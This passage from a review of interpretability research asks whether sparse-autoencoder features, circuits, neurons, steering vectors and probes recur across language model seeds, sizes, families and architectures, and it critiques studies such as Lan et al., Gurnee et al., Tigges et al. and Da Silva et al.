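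Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) made this broader kind of comparison in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They paired each feature in one model's SAE with the feature in the other model's SAE whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. They then dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose top tokens had no keyword in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. Typically, about 20% of the pairs remained. They used SVCCA and RSA to compare these pairs' decoder vectors, the directions an SAE adds together to rebuild an activation. As a control, they re-paired the same features at random.

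The middle layers matched best. Layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B had an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. Their RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs. Linear combinations of the features therefore corresponded well, but the distances between features agreed only weakly.

Lan and colleagues also tested groups of features related to particular concepts. Emotion features in two Pythia models scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairs. Country features in two Gemma models scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 for random pairs, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In Pythia, random pairs scored 0.05 for a group of 228 features and 0.15 for a group of 24, so a raw score from a small group is easy to overinterpret.

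These results describe a selected minority of features, and the selection favours agreement because a pair was kept only if its features shared a keyword. Pairing by correlation also restricted the study to models with the same tokenizer, and each main comparison was within a single developer's series (Pythia, Gemma or Llama). The study is good evidence that feature spaces resemble one another across sizes and versions, but it provides little evidence about whether they do across developers.

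Cosine missed shared features in the two-dimensional example. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a May 2026 preprint, independent researcher Jordan McCann reports that SAEs can also fail to transfer between seeds when the cosines are high. McCann trained SAEs on nine seeds of Pythia-70m and matched their decoder vectors. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of features had a partner with a cosine above 0.5, and the best matches averaged 0.91 to 0.93. But when McCann applied one seed's SAE to another seed's activations, the reconstruction in most layers was worse than predicting the average activation. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch of activations, the same SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

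McCann recommends reporting decoder cosine similarity together with reconstruction before and after rotation. This is sound advice because decoder vectors describe only how an SAE produces its output, and the encoder also has to encode the other model's activations correctly.

The explanation is less certain. McCann finds that the fitted rotations are statistically indistinguishable from random ones. But a random rotation in 512 dimensions should leave corresponding directions nearly perpendicular, as in the two-dimensional example, so it is hard to see how the uncorrected decoder vectors could match at above 0.9. They could match because the SAEs started training from identical weights and stayed close to them, a possibility that should be ruled out.

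The recovered reconstruction scores might show only that the rotation lined up the main directions of variation. In McCann's toy transformer, an SAE explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with a matching mean and covariance, almost as much as in the rotated activations. A more direct test is whether individual features fire on the same tokens. In Pythia-70m, their average correlation rose from nearly zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation, depending on the layer. This is a clear improvement, but it leaves much of the difference between seeds unexplained.

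### Comparing algorithms without writing them down

Two models could have similar features but combine them differently. Sun and Toneva therefore try to test whether two models run the same algorithm, without requiring anyone to describe that algorithm. In their terms, an interpretation is a human-readable account of how a model performs a task, and its implementations are all the models it correctly describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. A graded version measures the distance between the two sets of implementations and counts the interpretations as equivalent if that distance is below a chosen tolerance.

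Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva approximate the test with a score they call congruity.

1. Start with model A and alter components that lie outside its circuit for the task. The altered copy should still run the same algorithm.
2. Check whether A's activations are closer to those of the altered copy or to those of model B. Closeness here means how well a linear map converts one set of activations into the other.
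3. Do the same starting from model B, and repeat with new altered copies.

If the models run the same algorithm, B and A's altered copy should each be the closer one to A about half the time, and the score approaches 1. If each model is always closer to its own copy than to the other model, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on models whose mechanisms they knew. They hand-wrote six transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They then generated 100 variants of each, with different weights and architectures. Variants of the same solution had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions and only 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions. The score therefore reflected how closely related two solutions were, as well as whether they were the same.

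The second test used the indirect-object task in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Earlier studies had found one circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one in several sizes of Pythia. Congruity scores matched this grouping, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva conclude that, for this task, interpreting Pythia-160M would be enough to understand Pythia-2.8B.

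However, this test can't separate the effect of sharing a circuit from the effect of belonging to the same family. The GPT-2 models share a circuit, but they also share training data and a tokenizer, and any of these could make their activations similar. A better test would include two families with the same circuit, or one family with two circuits. Some pairs from different families, such as Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium, also scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva don't have a firm explanation. Researchers need to know which components lie outside the circuit to use the procedure, so they still have to find the circuit even though they don't have to interpret it.

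In a third test, Sun and Toneva compared tasks within GPT-2, asking which kinds of next-token prediction resemble naming a word's part of speech. The baseline, predicting any token at all, had a congruity of 0.48 with the part-of-speech task. Predicting closing brackets or the punctuation that ends a sentence scored significantly higher, which fits the idea that these predictions depend mostly on grammar. Predicting articles and prepositions scored no higher than the baseline. Since the baseline is already 0.48, a score near 0.5 evidently doesn't mean that two computations are half the same in any useful sense.

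Sun and Toneva also prove upper and lower bounds that relate similarity of activations to equivalence of interpretations. The upper bound becomes loose when an interpretation is so abstract that very different circuits count as implementing it. For example, "the model finds the right name" is true of almost any model that solves the indirect-object task, so sharing that interpretation is weak evidence that two models have similar internals.

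### When one network has many explanations

These comparisons would be simpler if each model had only one correct explanation for each behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is true in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They borrowed the term "identifiability" from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of parameter values. In their sense, an explanation is identifiable if only one candidate meets the standards of interpretability research.

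Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they found an average of about 536 ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm required. They found such neurons for both algorithms, with 159 perfect mappings in total.

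Two researchers studying identical copies of the network could publish different circuits from the 85 and appear to have found different mechanisms. Different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia therefore do not necessarily mean that the models have different mechanisms. Finding the same algorithm in both models is also weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems, because a researcher who looks only for that algorithm may miss others that fit equally well.

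It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models are far larger than these networks, which would suggest more readings, but they also perform far more tasks, which would suggest fewer. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that the problem might fade in large models, but think that anyone who expects this should explain why.

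Stricter standards could reduce the number of candidate circuits. In the XOR experiment, a circuit only had to give the right answers by itself. Researchers can also require that components outside the circuit have no effect on the behaviour, which would probably eliminate many of the 85 circuits. Preferring the smallest circuit helps less. It didn't single out one explanation in these experiments, and an extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different algorithm.

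Another response is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique as long as people can use it to predict and control what a model does. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, and it suggests a workable way to compare models. A researcher can use the explanation of model A to predict the effect of an intervention in model B, and then carry out the intervention, instead of asking whether the two circuit diagrams match.

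Researchers who want to compare circuits need a baseline like the one Paulo and Belrose supplied for SAEs. They can repeat the circuit search within each model, using different prompts or search settings, and measure how much the results vary. If the circuits from two models differ no more than the circuits from two searches of one model, the comparison gives no reason to think the models have different mechanisms.

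## Which circuits and neurons reappear in other model families?

Retraining a network from a new random seed is probably the smallest change that produces a different model. A detail that doesn't recur across seeds is unlikely to recur across sizes, families or architectures, so the comparison of seeds comes first.

### Neurons in five copies of GPT-2

Few individual neurons reappear even when the same model is retrained from a different random seed. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. The copies of each model had the same architecture and training data but different seeds. For every neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over 100 million tokens.

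The best of many thousands of correlations can be high by luck, so the researchers needed a baseline. They turned each layer of the other copies into random mixtures of its neurons and searched again for the best match. A neuron's score was

excess correlation = average over the other copies of (best match among real neurons − best match among mixtures).

For example, a neuron whose best matches averaged 0.8 among real neurons and 0.2 among mixtures would score 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if it scored above 0.5, though they acknowledged that this threshold was arbitrary.

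In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) were universal. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and higher in GPT-2 small, at 4.2%. A neuron with a close counterpart in one copy of a model usually had one in the other copies too, at a similar depth.

Most universal neurons had a clear function. Some respond to a particular letter and to words that begin with it, one fires when the previous token contains a comma, and another responds to medical writing. Others are easier to describe by their effect on the output. One lowers the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. A few make the model more or less certain about the next token, and some can in effect switch off an attention head by making it attend to the first token of the text.

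The copies may share more than 1% to 5% of what they have learned, because two copies can represent the same concept with different combinations of neurons, which this test would miss. The universal neurons are also probably more important than the average neuron. They have unusually large weights, and training penalised large weights, so these would probably have shrunk if they weren't useful.

### Small networks that learn the same sums

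Researchers can compare whole algorithms in small networks trained on arithmetic. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai et al., 2023) includes results for four networks that learned addition modulo 113 from different seeds. Each network places the numbers around several circles, and each circle has a frequency, which is how many times the sequence from 0 to 112 wraps around it. The four networks used frequencies 16, 30 and 56; 43, 49, 52 and 53; 19, 25, 33 and 56; and 11, 12 and 18. All four had almost no error, and the proposed algorithm explained 95% to 98% of the variation in their output scores. The networks therefore seem to have learned the same algorithm with almost entirely different frequencies.

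The evidence for a common algorithm is weaker on a harder problem, combining the rotations and reflections of a 59-sided polygon. The same explanation accounted for only 46% to 68% of the variation in three networks on this problem.

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues report a bigger difference, an apparent counterexample to universality. In the clock algorithm, the network adds the angles of the two numbers, as if turning the hand of a clock. In the pizza algorithm, it averages the two points on the circle and works out the answer from the direction of their midpoint. Networks switched abruptly between the two algorithms as the experimenters varied network width and attention strength. Many ran several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel. Since design settings controlled the switch, the difference probably isn't just due to luck in training.

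*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and pizza algorithms are both versions of a more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from 0 to 11 by its remainders on division by 3 and by 4. Each remainder leaves a few evenly spaced candidates, and only one candidate fits both remainders. One of the published pizza networks does something similar with 59 numbers. Its neurons with frequency 15 respond to numbers about 59/15, or 3.93, apart, so a neuron that responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to the numbers four above and four below it. Groups of neurons with other frequencies rule out the wrong candidates. A clock network shows the same pattern.

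If this is right, whether the networks share a mechanism depends on how detailed the description is. A looser description covers more networks but is less useful for predicting what each will do. Someone who knows only that a network narrows down a list of candidates can't tell which neurons to ablate to remove a particular frequency.

### Pythia at different sizes and stages of training

Language models allow a similar comparison on more natural tasks. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) measured the behaviour of Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and searched for circuits in those with up to 2.8 billion. They did both at checkpoints spread over 300 billion tokens of training. Their four tasks were the indirect-object task, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, making a verb agree with its subject,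 and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) because patching every connection in every checkpoint would have taken too long. EAP-IG estimates the effect of patching all the connections in a fixed number of passes. They ranked the connections and kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. For the indirect-object and year tasks, they then scored the heads in each circuit for four functions known from other models: induction, name moving, succession and copy suppression. Successor heads raise the probability of "Friday" after "Thursday", for example, and copy-suppression heads lower the probability of an earlier word that the model is about to repeat.

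In most of the models, induction heads formed soon after two billion tokens. Name movers formed between two and eight billion tokens, just before or while the model learned the indirect-object task. Beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn the tasks any sooner. On the indirect-object task, the two largest models learned more slowly than the mid-sized ones, at about the pace of Pythia-160M.

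Individual heads were less stable. Some lost their function later in training, but other heads took over and the model could still perform the task. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the algorithm stayed the same over time and was similar across model sizes, although larger models used more components. This is good evidence for simple tasks within Pythia. But as with Trott's previous-token heads, the similar timing across models may be largely due to their shared training data.

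The study also provides a comparison between families, because earlier researchers had found the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Copy-suppression heads hurt performance in that model by suppressing the correct name, but in Pythia they help by suppressing the wrong one. Researchers who checked only which types of head were present would have counted this as a match.

### Comparing numbers in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

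In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) tested a circuit across families more directly. They gave six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" and compared the scores for "Yes" and "No". Every model got at least 98% right. They then paired each question whose answer was "Yes" with the same question with its numbers swapped, and patched activations from the "Yes" version into the "No" version one head at a time. A head's patching score is 0 if its activation changed nothing and 1 if it restored the whole difference between the two versions.

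They also checked where in the model the answer first becomes visible. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the two directions in which the residual stream activations vary most, plotted the activations along them, and looked at whether the "Yes" and "No" questions formed separate groups.

| Model | Three highest head scores | Layer of the top head | Groups already separate on entering that layer? |
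|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32, 0.28, 0.17 | 17 of 28 | No |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37, 0.20, 0.07 | 24 of 36 | No |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33, 0.17, 0.16 | 22 of 36 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22, 0.13, 0.12 | 18 of 28 | No |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.23, 0.09, 0.07 | 15 of 32 | Yes, from layer 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 0.08, 0.07, 0.07 | 25 of 42 | Partly, from layer 18 |

In all four Qwen models, the groups separated just after the layer with the top head, which was 61% to 67% of the way through the network. Adding a multiple of the head's main direction to its output shifted the answer steadily and often reversed it. Bhardia and colleagues infer that one or two heads create the "greater than" signal in Qwen. In Llama and Gemma, they think the signal arises earlier and is spread over many heads. In all six models, patching at the first digit of each number changed the answer, as expected, since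 that digit usually decides the comparison.

The head scores support this contrast for Gemma but not for Llama. Llama's top head scored 2.6 times as high as its runner-up, compared with 1.7 times in Qwen2.5-7B. Llama does differ in its earlier separation, but that evidence depends on PCA. The top two PCA directions could easily miss a signal that a trained probe would find, so the answer may be present earlier in the Qwen models too.

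The circuit is also less uniform within Qwen than the summary suggests. In the two smallest models, an earlier head feeds the main heads, and the strongest of these paths scored 0.25 and 0.15. The strongest path that Bhardia and colleagues list for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.06 and doesn't involve its top head, and the strongest for Qwen3-4B scored only 0.02. They still describe the structure, an earlier head feeding the main heads, as consistent across Qwen.

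They didn't trace paths in Llama or Gemma because they had no clear set of heads to start from. They accept that a circuit could exist there in a form their tools can't isolate. The Llama and Gemma models also differ from the others in more than family, since they are the two largest and the only two labelled as instruction-tuned. The study shows that a description based on Qwen doesn't fit Gemma and may not fit Llama, but it doesn't show what those models do instead.

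### One search method in six families

Showing that a method works in many families is easier than showing that it finds the same circuit in each. Seth and colleagues used their toolkit, CircuitKIT, to run EAP-IG on the indirect-object and year tasks in six models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 billion parameters. This gave 12 circuits.

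Every circuit recovered at least 91% of the behaviour under activation patching. The results varied much more when the researchers set everything outside the circuit to zero. Phi-2's circuit then kept all of the behaviour on the indirect-object task, while Gemma's kept 24%. Repeating the search on different samples of prompts gave similar circuits, with overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92, where 1 means identical. For comparison, two random selections of components would overlap by about 0.54, because each circuit kept about 70% of the model's components.

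None of these measurements compares one family's circuit with another's, and two models can both show high recovery while using different mechanisms. For example, in a separate experiment on GPT-2 small, Seth and colleagues tried six search methods on the indirect-object task and compared each method's 15 highest-ranked components with 15 heads from the published circuit. One method's circuit recovered 89% of the behaviour when measured by patching and all of it when measured by ablation, but its top 15 components included none of those heads, and 12 were feed-forward components. If two search methods can find such different circuits in one model, similar recovery scores in six families are weak evidence of a shared circuit.

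### Copying from irrelevant context

Even where individual heads don't match across families, the heads in each family may be organised in the same way. One test of this looked at contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to repeat tokens from earlier in the prompt even when they are irrelevant. For instance, in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", the first sentence makes "Tokyo" a more likely next token. Earlier work by Niu and colleagues (2025) identified heads that contribute to this and argued that they were largely specific to one kind of relation, such as countries and capitals.

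Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, doubted that the heads were so specialised. They built prompts for 19 relations in four groups, including parts and wholes, and objects and their attributes. For each relation, they searched Llama-3.1-8B for the 80 heads, out of 1,024, whose ablation best restored the model's preference for the right answer. They ran further searches on a mixture of relations from each group and on a mixture of all 19. Their measure was

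recovery = (margin after ablation − margin with the distracting sentence) / (margin without the sentence − margin with it),

where the margin is the score of the right answer minus the score of the distracting one. A recovery of 1 means that the ablation exactly cancelled the harm, and higher values mean that it overshot.

The 80 heads found on the mixture of all relations had an average recovery of 1.46, slightly above the 1.40 for heads found on the relation being tested. Random sets of 80 heads made results slightly worse. The mixture set shared an average of 33 heads with each single-relation set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Zheng and Shi conclude that most of the effect comes from a shared core of heads, with smaller contributions from heads specific to a group or relation.

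They then repeated the analyses in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, searching for heads again in each model. The general set shared an average of 41 heads with the group sets in Mistral (6 expected by chance), 46 in Qwen (8 by chance) and 40 in Llama (6 by chance). In all three models, heads found on one relation worked best on that relation, less well on others in its group and least well on relations outside it.

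The average overlaps are much better evidence for a shared core than the finding that, in both Mistral and Qwen, 79 of the 80 general heads turned up in at least one single-relation search. With 19 searches, a head has many chances to turn up. If every search had picked 80 heads at random, about 63 of the 80 general heads would have turned up at least once in Mistral and about 70 in Qwen.

The models share a pattern in how their heads divide the work. Zheng and Shi didn't try to match Llama's heads with Qwen's, so the shared core could work differently in each model. They also give figures on side effects only for Llama, where accuracy on ordinary relation questions was 83% before ablating the general set and 84% after. Reducing entrainment in Qwen would require finding the relevant heads separately and checking the side effects in that model.

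### Transformer against Mamba

Another architecture may lack the components that a finding is about. Mamba, for example, has no attention heads and hardly any counterpart to ordinary feed-forward neurons. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) therefore compared SAE features in Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. These models share a tokenizer and were trained on the same dataset, so architecture is the main difference between them.

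They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each layer of both models and ran a million tokens through them. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. As baselines, they repeated the comparison with a Pythia trained from another seed, and with a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia.

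| Pythia features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a Pythia from another seed | 0.73 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.68 |
| Random SAEs | below about 0.20 |

Most of the shortfall from a correlation of 1 therefore also appeared between the two Pythia models, which share an architecture. For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the best correlation in Mamba was within 0.05 of the best correlation in the other Pythia. Matching features also occurred at similar relative depths. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so a feature in Pythia's layer 4 would typically have its match around Mamba's layer 8.

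This is the best-controlled comparison described here, because the second Pythia shows how much disagreement to expect between models of the same design. However, the researchers inspected matched pairs by hand and found that complexity affects the correlations, so a pair with a lower score isn't necessarily further apart in meaning. Correlation also can't show whether the models use matched features in the same way.

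They examined how Mamba performs induction and report a circuit with a structure analogous to the one in transformers. One difference is that Mamba often writes information about a token into its running state one position late, at the next token, which they call the off-by-one motif. A short convolution, which mixes each position with the few before it, causes the delay. They see no such general trend in how transformers pass information between tokens. A researcher who patched Mamba's state only at the token itself could therefore miss the information and wrongly conclude that the circuit was absent. The comparison is qualitative and does not measure how similar the two circuits are.

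### When a head passes three tests and fails the fourth

Most of these comparisons assume that researchers can tell what a head does in at least one model. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026), a June 2026 preprint, casts doubt on that assumption. The transfer in its title is between two prompts in the same model, not between models.

Quirke studied instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B on five kinds of problem: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times. The heads in his main set of examples had already passed three tests. Ablating them reduced performance on one kind of problem more than on the others. A simple classifier could read information about the task from their activations. In eight of the nine examples, restoring the original activations of the head or set of heads at the prompt's tokens repaired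 at least 70% of the damage from ablation.

The fourth test moves the activation to another prompt. If a head carries an instruction to add, inserting its activation from an addition problem into a matching subtraction problem should make the sum more likely. In Qwen's clock-time problems, this insertion raised the log-probability of the sum by 1.21. But when Quirke inserted activations from prompts with the same operation as the target, the log-probability rose by 1.34. The head was therefore carrying general information about the prompt rather than a specific instruction to add. In all eight examples that had passed the repair test, the transfer had no effect, worked in the wrong direction or did no better than the controls.

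The study is narrower than its title suggests. Full transfer tests covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type, and didn't include feed-forward layers. Quirke also tested his method on a state known to be transferable. When the prompt left the task open, the intervention raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80%, but it never succeeded when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite operation. Since the head tests all had to override an explicit request, their failure doesn't prove that the heads carry no instruction.

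Even so, the result means that finding heads in a second model by ablation, decoding and repair shows that both models have heads that matter for the task, but not that those heads perform the same computation. The number-comparison study has a related weakness. In its prompts, the first number is greater exactly when the answer is "Yes", so a head that only promotes "Yes" would look like a "greater than" head. Adding questions of the form "Is 1923 < 1987?" would distinguish the two.

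### What recurs, and at which level

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four kinds of universality, and the evidence differs between them. Functional universality means that two models give the same outputs for the same inputs. The models in these studies mostly meet this condition because researchers choose tasks that all of them can do. Algorithmic universality means that the models take the same steps. The evidence for this is good across sizes of Pythia on simple tasks, but mixed across model families. In modular addition, whether models take the same steps depends on the level of detail at which the steps are compared.

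Representational universality, meaning that models contain the same information, has the widest support. It has been found across seeds and between Pythia and Mamba. Implementation universality, meaning that individual components specialise in the same way, holds for some general-purpose heads, such as induction heads, and for a small minority of neurons. It often fails for finer details, such as how many heads perform the same function and whether a head helps or hurts. Even within Qwen, the 1.7-billion-parameter model has two main heads for comparing numbers, while the 4-billion-parameter model has one.

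Some of this pattern may come from the tests, since abstract descriptions are easier to satisfy than detailed ones. The percentages also aren't comparable, because they use different units, thresholds and baselines. Gurnee and colleagues found that about 1% of neurons in GPT-2 medium were universal, while over 55% of Pythia's SAE features had a correlation above 0.7 with a feature in Mamba. When the Mamba study applied its own measure to neurons, the average best correlation was 0.29, compared with 0.68 for features, so the choice of unit alone makes a large difference.

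The studies that cross families also use different tests on different tasks. Comparing numbers appears to depend on the family and contextual entrainment doesn't, but Bhardia and colleagues looked for a few dominant heads, while Zheng and Shi measured overlap between searches within each model. Either result might have been different under the other test. Neither study could compare two seeds of the same model, as the Mamba study did, so it is unclear how much of the difference between Qwen and Llama would also appear between two seeds of one Llama model. Running both tests on both tasks would be a feasible next step, since each study includes Qwen2.5-7B and a Llama model with about eight billion parameters.

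## Do steering vectors and probes work beyond the models they were found in?

Steering vectors and probes are easier than circuits to test in a second model because each has an obvious standard of success. A steering vector should change the model's behaviour, and a probe should correctly detect its concept. Researchers can either use the same method to build a new vector or probe from the second model's activations, or transfer the original using a map between the two models' activations.

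Rebuilding a probe or steering vector in a second model tests whether the method for finding it generalises. Success is weak evidence that the two models represent a concept in corresponding ways, because the method could produce an unrelated direction in each. Transferring the original probe or vector to the second model tests the correspondence more directly, but the result also depends on the map between the two models' activations.

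### Rebuilding three methods in up to 36 models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three published steering methods in up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original studies of these methods had covered only a few models.

DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", is meant to make answers more factual. It uses the logit lens, which applies a model's final output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer to get a provisional prediction. DoLa picks the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the final one and scores each reasonably likely token by

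score = log(final probability / probability at the earlier layer).

DoLa is based on the assumption that factual knowledge enters in the later layers, so it treats a large rise in an answer's probability there as a sign of truth. Suppose a wrong answer's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.35 in those layers and the right answer's rises from 0.02 to 0.30. The model would normally give the wrong answer, but DoLa selects the right one because its probability rose 15-fold, while the wrong answer's rose less than twofold.

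The original study tested DoLa only on the first Llama family, and Da Silva and colleagues found a mistake in its scoring. The evaluation left out the softmax that normalises the scores above into log-probabilities. Since most answers contain several tokens, adding up unnormalised scores can reward or penalise an answer for its length. One measure on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt people into popular misconceptions, is the share of probability that a model gives to true answers. The original study reported that DoLa raised this share from 0.41 to 0.64 in Llama 7B. With the softmax restored, DoLa raised it only to 0.52, about half the reported gain.

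Of the ten models that Da Silva and colleagues tested, only Llama 7B and Pythia-6.9B improved clearly on this measure. Six changed by 0.01 at most, and the two Qwen 2 models got worse, the larger one falling from 0.63 to 0.46. But on a second benchmark, which tests completing news articles, Pythia's accuracy fell from 51% to 48%.

To find out why, the researchers traced the probabilities of right and wrong answers through the layers. Both stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer. Contrasting layers can't help much in that case. If both answers start at 0.001, and the right one ends at 0.30 and the wrong one at 0.35, they have risen 300-fold and 350-fold, so the wrong answer still ranks higher.

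### Compressing a task into a vector

The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, concern tasks that a model picks up from examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", for instance, a model can supply the antonym "small". Both methods are attempts to extract the task as a vector, so that the model performs it without examples.

A researcher builds a function vector in three steps.

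1. Record each attention head's average output over many prompts that contain ten examples of the task.
2. Fill other prompts with randomly paired, uninformative examples. Insert each head's average output into them and rank the heads by how far this restores the right answer.
3. Add up the average outputs of the top-ranked heads. Multiply the sum by a chosen strength and add it to the residual stream at one layer of a prompt without examples.

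A task vector takes less work because the researcher copies the residual stream at one layer from a prompt with five examples and substitutes it at the same layer of a prompt with no examples.

Da Silva and colleagues tested both methods on 11 tasks: antonyms, past tenses, capital cities, and translation in both directions between English and four other languages. They tried every layer and compared the best result with the same model's accuracy with five examples in its prompt. The table gives the percentage of model-task combinations that passed each threshold.

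| Share of five-example accuracy reached | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, after search | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

The default settings are close to those of the original study and are probably what another researcher would try first. They worked in only a fifth of cases at the 90% threshold. Searching over the number of heads and the strength raised this to about half, so many of the failures came from the settings.

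The figure after the search probably overstates performance, because the best of many settings scored on little data will usually look better than it is. The researchers tried eight numbers of heads and eight strengths at each layer, which makes 2,048 settings in a 32-layer model, and scored them on only 50 word pairs.

The function-vector recipe is based on the assumption that a few attention heads carry the task, but this doesn't fit some of the cases where the recipe eventually works. In GPT-J, one of the models in the original study, performance levelled off after ten heads. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, however, the vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads. Translation out of English also tended to need more heads than the other tasks. Adding heads can make the vector longer, but the search varied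 strength separately, so length probably isn't the whole explanation.

Da Silva and colleagues then compared the models' depth, width, number of heads, vocabulary size, attention type, activation function and context length, but found no pattern that explained which models could be steered. Only Gemma 2 9B stood out. Its developers trained it partly to imitate a larger model, and its logit-lens predictions were almost certain even in early layers. Post-training helped function vectors on average but hurt task vectors.

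Many recent models go through a second stage of pre-training on better text, which might cause the sharp late rise that makes DoLa ineffective. The researchers could test this more directly with OLMo's published checkpoints, which already showed the late rise after 100 billion tokens, very early in the first stage. They accept that evidence from one model isn't conclusive. The comparison of architectures is also inconclusive, because the models differ in training data and optimisation too, and either could hide the effect of a design choice.

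### What predicts unreliable steering?

Steering can also fail for some behaviours and succeed for others within a single model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied 36 sets of questions about assistant behaviour and personality in Llama 2-7B-Chat. It used contrastive activation addition, which starts from pairs of prompts, one that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations for the two prompts in each pair.

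Braun found two predictors of reliable steering. The first is how closely the activation differences from individual pairs agree in direction. For example, the average of (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) is close to both, whereas (1, 0) and (−0.9, 0.1) nearly cancel out, so their average represents neither. The second is how well the two classes of activations separate along the final steering vector. Braun infers that steering is unreliable when no single direction closely approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

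A researcher can calculate both measures before steering, so they are useful checks when rebuilding a vector in a new model. Braun tested only one model, so it is unknown whether the measures explain differences between models. He also compared seven wordings of the training prompts, and the resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Since one model can yield several different vectors for the same behaviour, two models whose vectors point in different directions may still represent that behaviour in the same way.

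Steering can also be weak because researchers chose the direction for its accuracy as a probe. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared probing and steering in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They started from the mean difference (the average activation with the concept minus the average without it) and gradually reduced the weight given to directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot. This helps a probe because such variation blurs the boundary between the classes.

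A probe's AUROC is the chance that it scores a random example with the concept higher than a random example without it, so 0.5 is guessing. The best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. But the truthfulness probes were poor steering vectors. At the same side effect on unrelated text, they shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness steered the model, but its AUROC as a probe was only 0.60. A team that finds an accurate probe in a new model therefore still has to test whether the same direction steers.

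### Fitting a map and measuring recovery

To carry a tool between models, researchers usually fit a linear map by ridge regression. Let X and Y hold the source's and the target's activations for the same prompts, centred as they are for CKA. Ridge regression finds the matrix W that minimises

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which limits overfitting, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The solution is W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, where I is the identity matrix. The prompts need no labels, because the regression predicts only the target's activations.

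*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) fitted such maps between 11 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model served as both source and target for every other, giving 110 ordered pairs.

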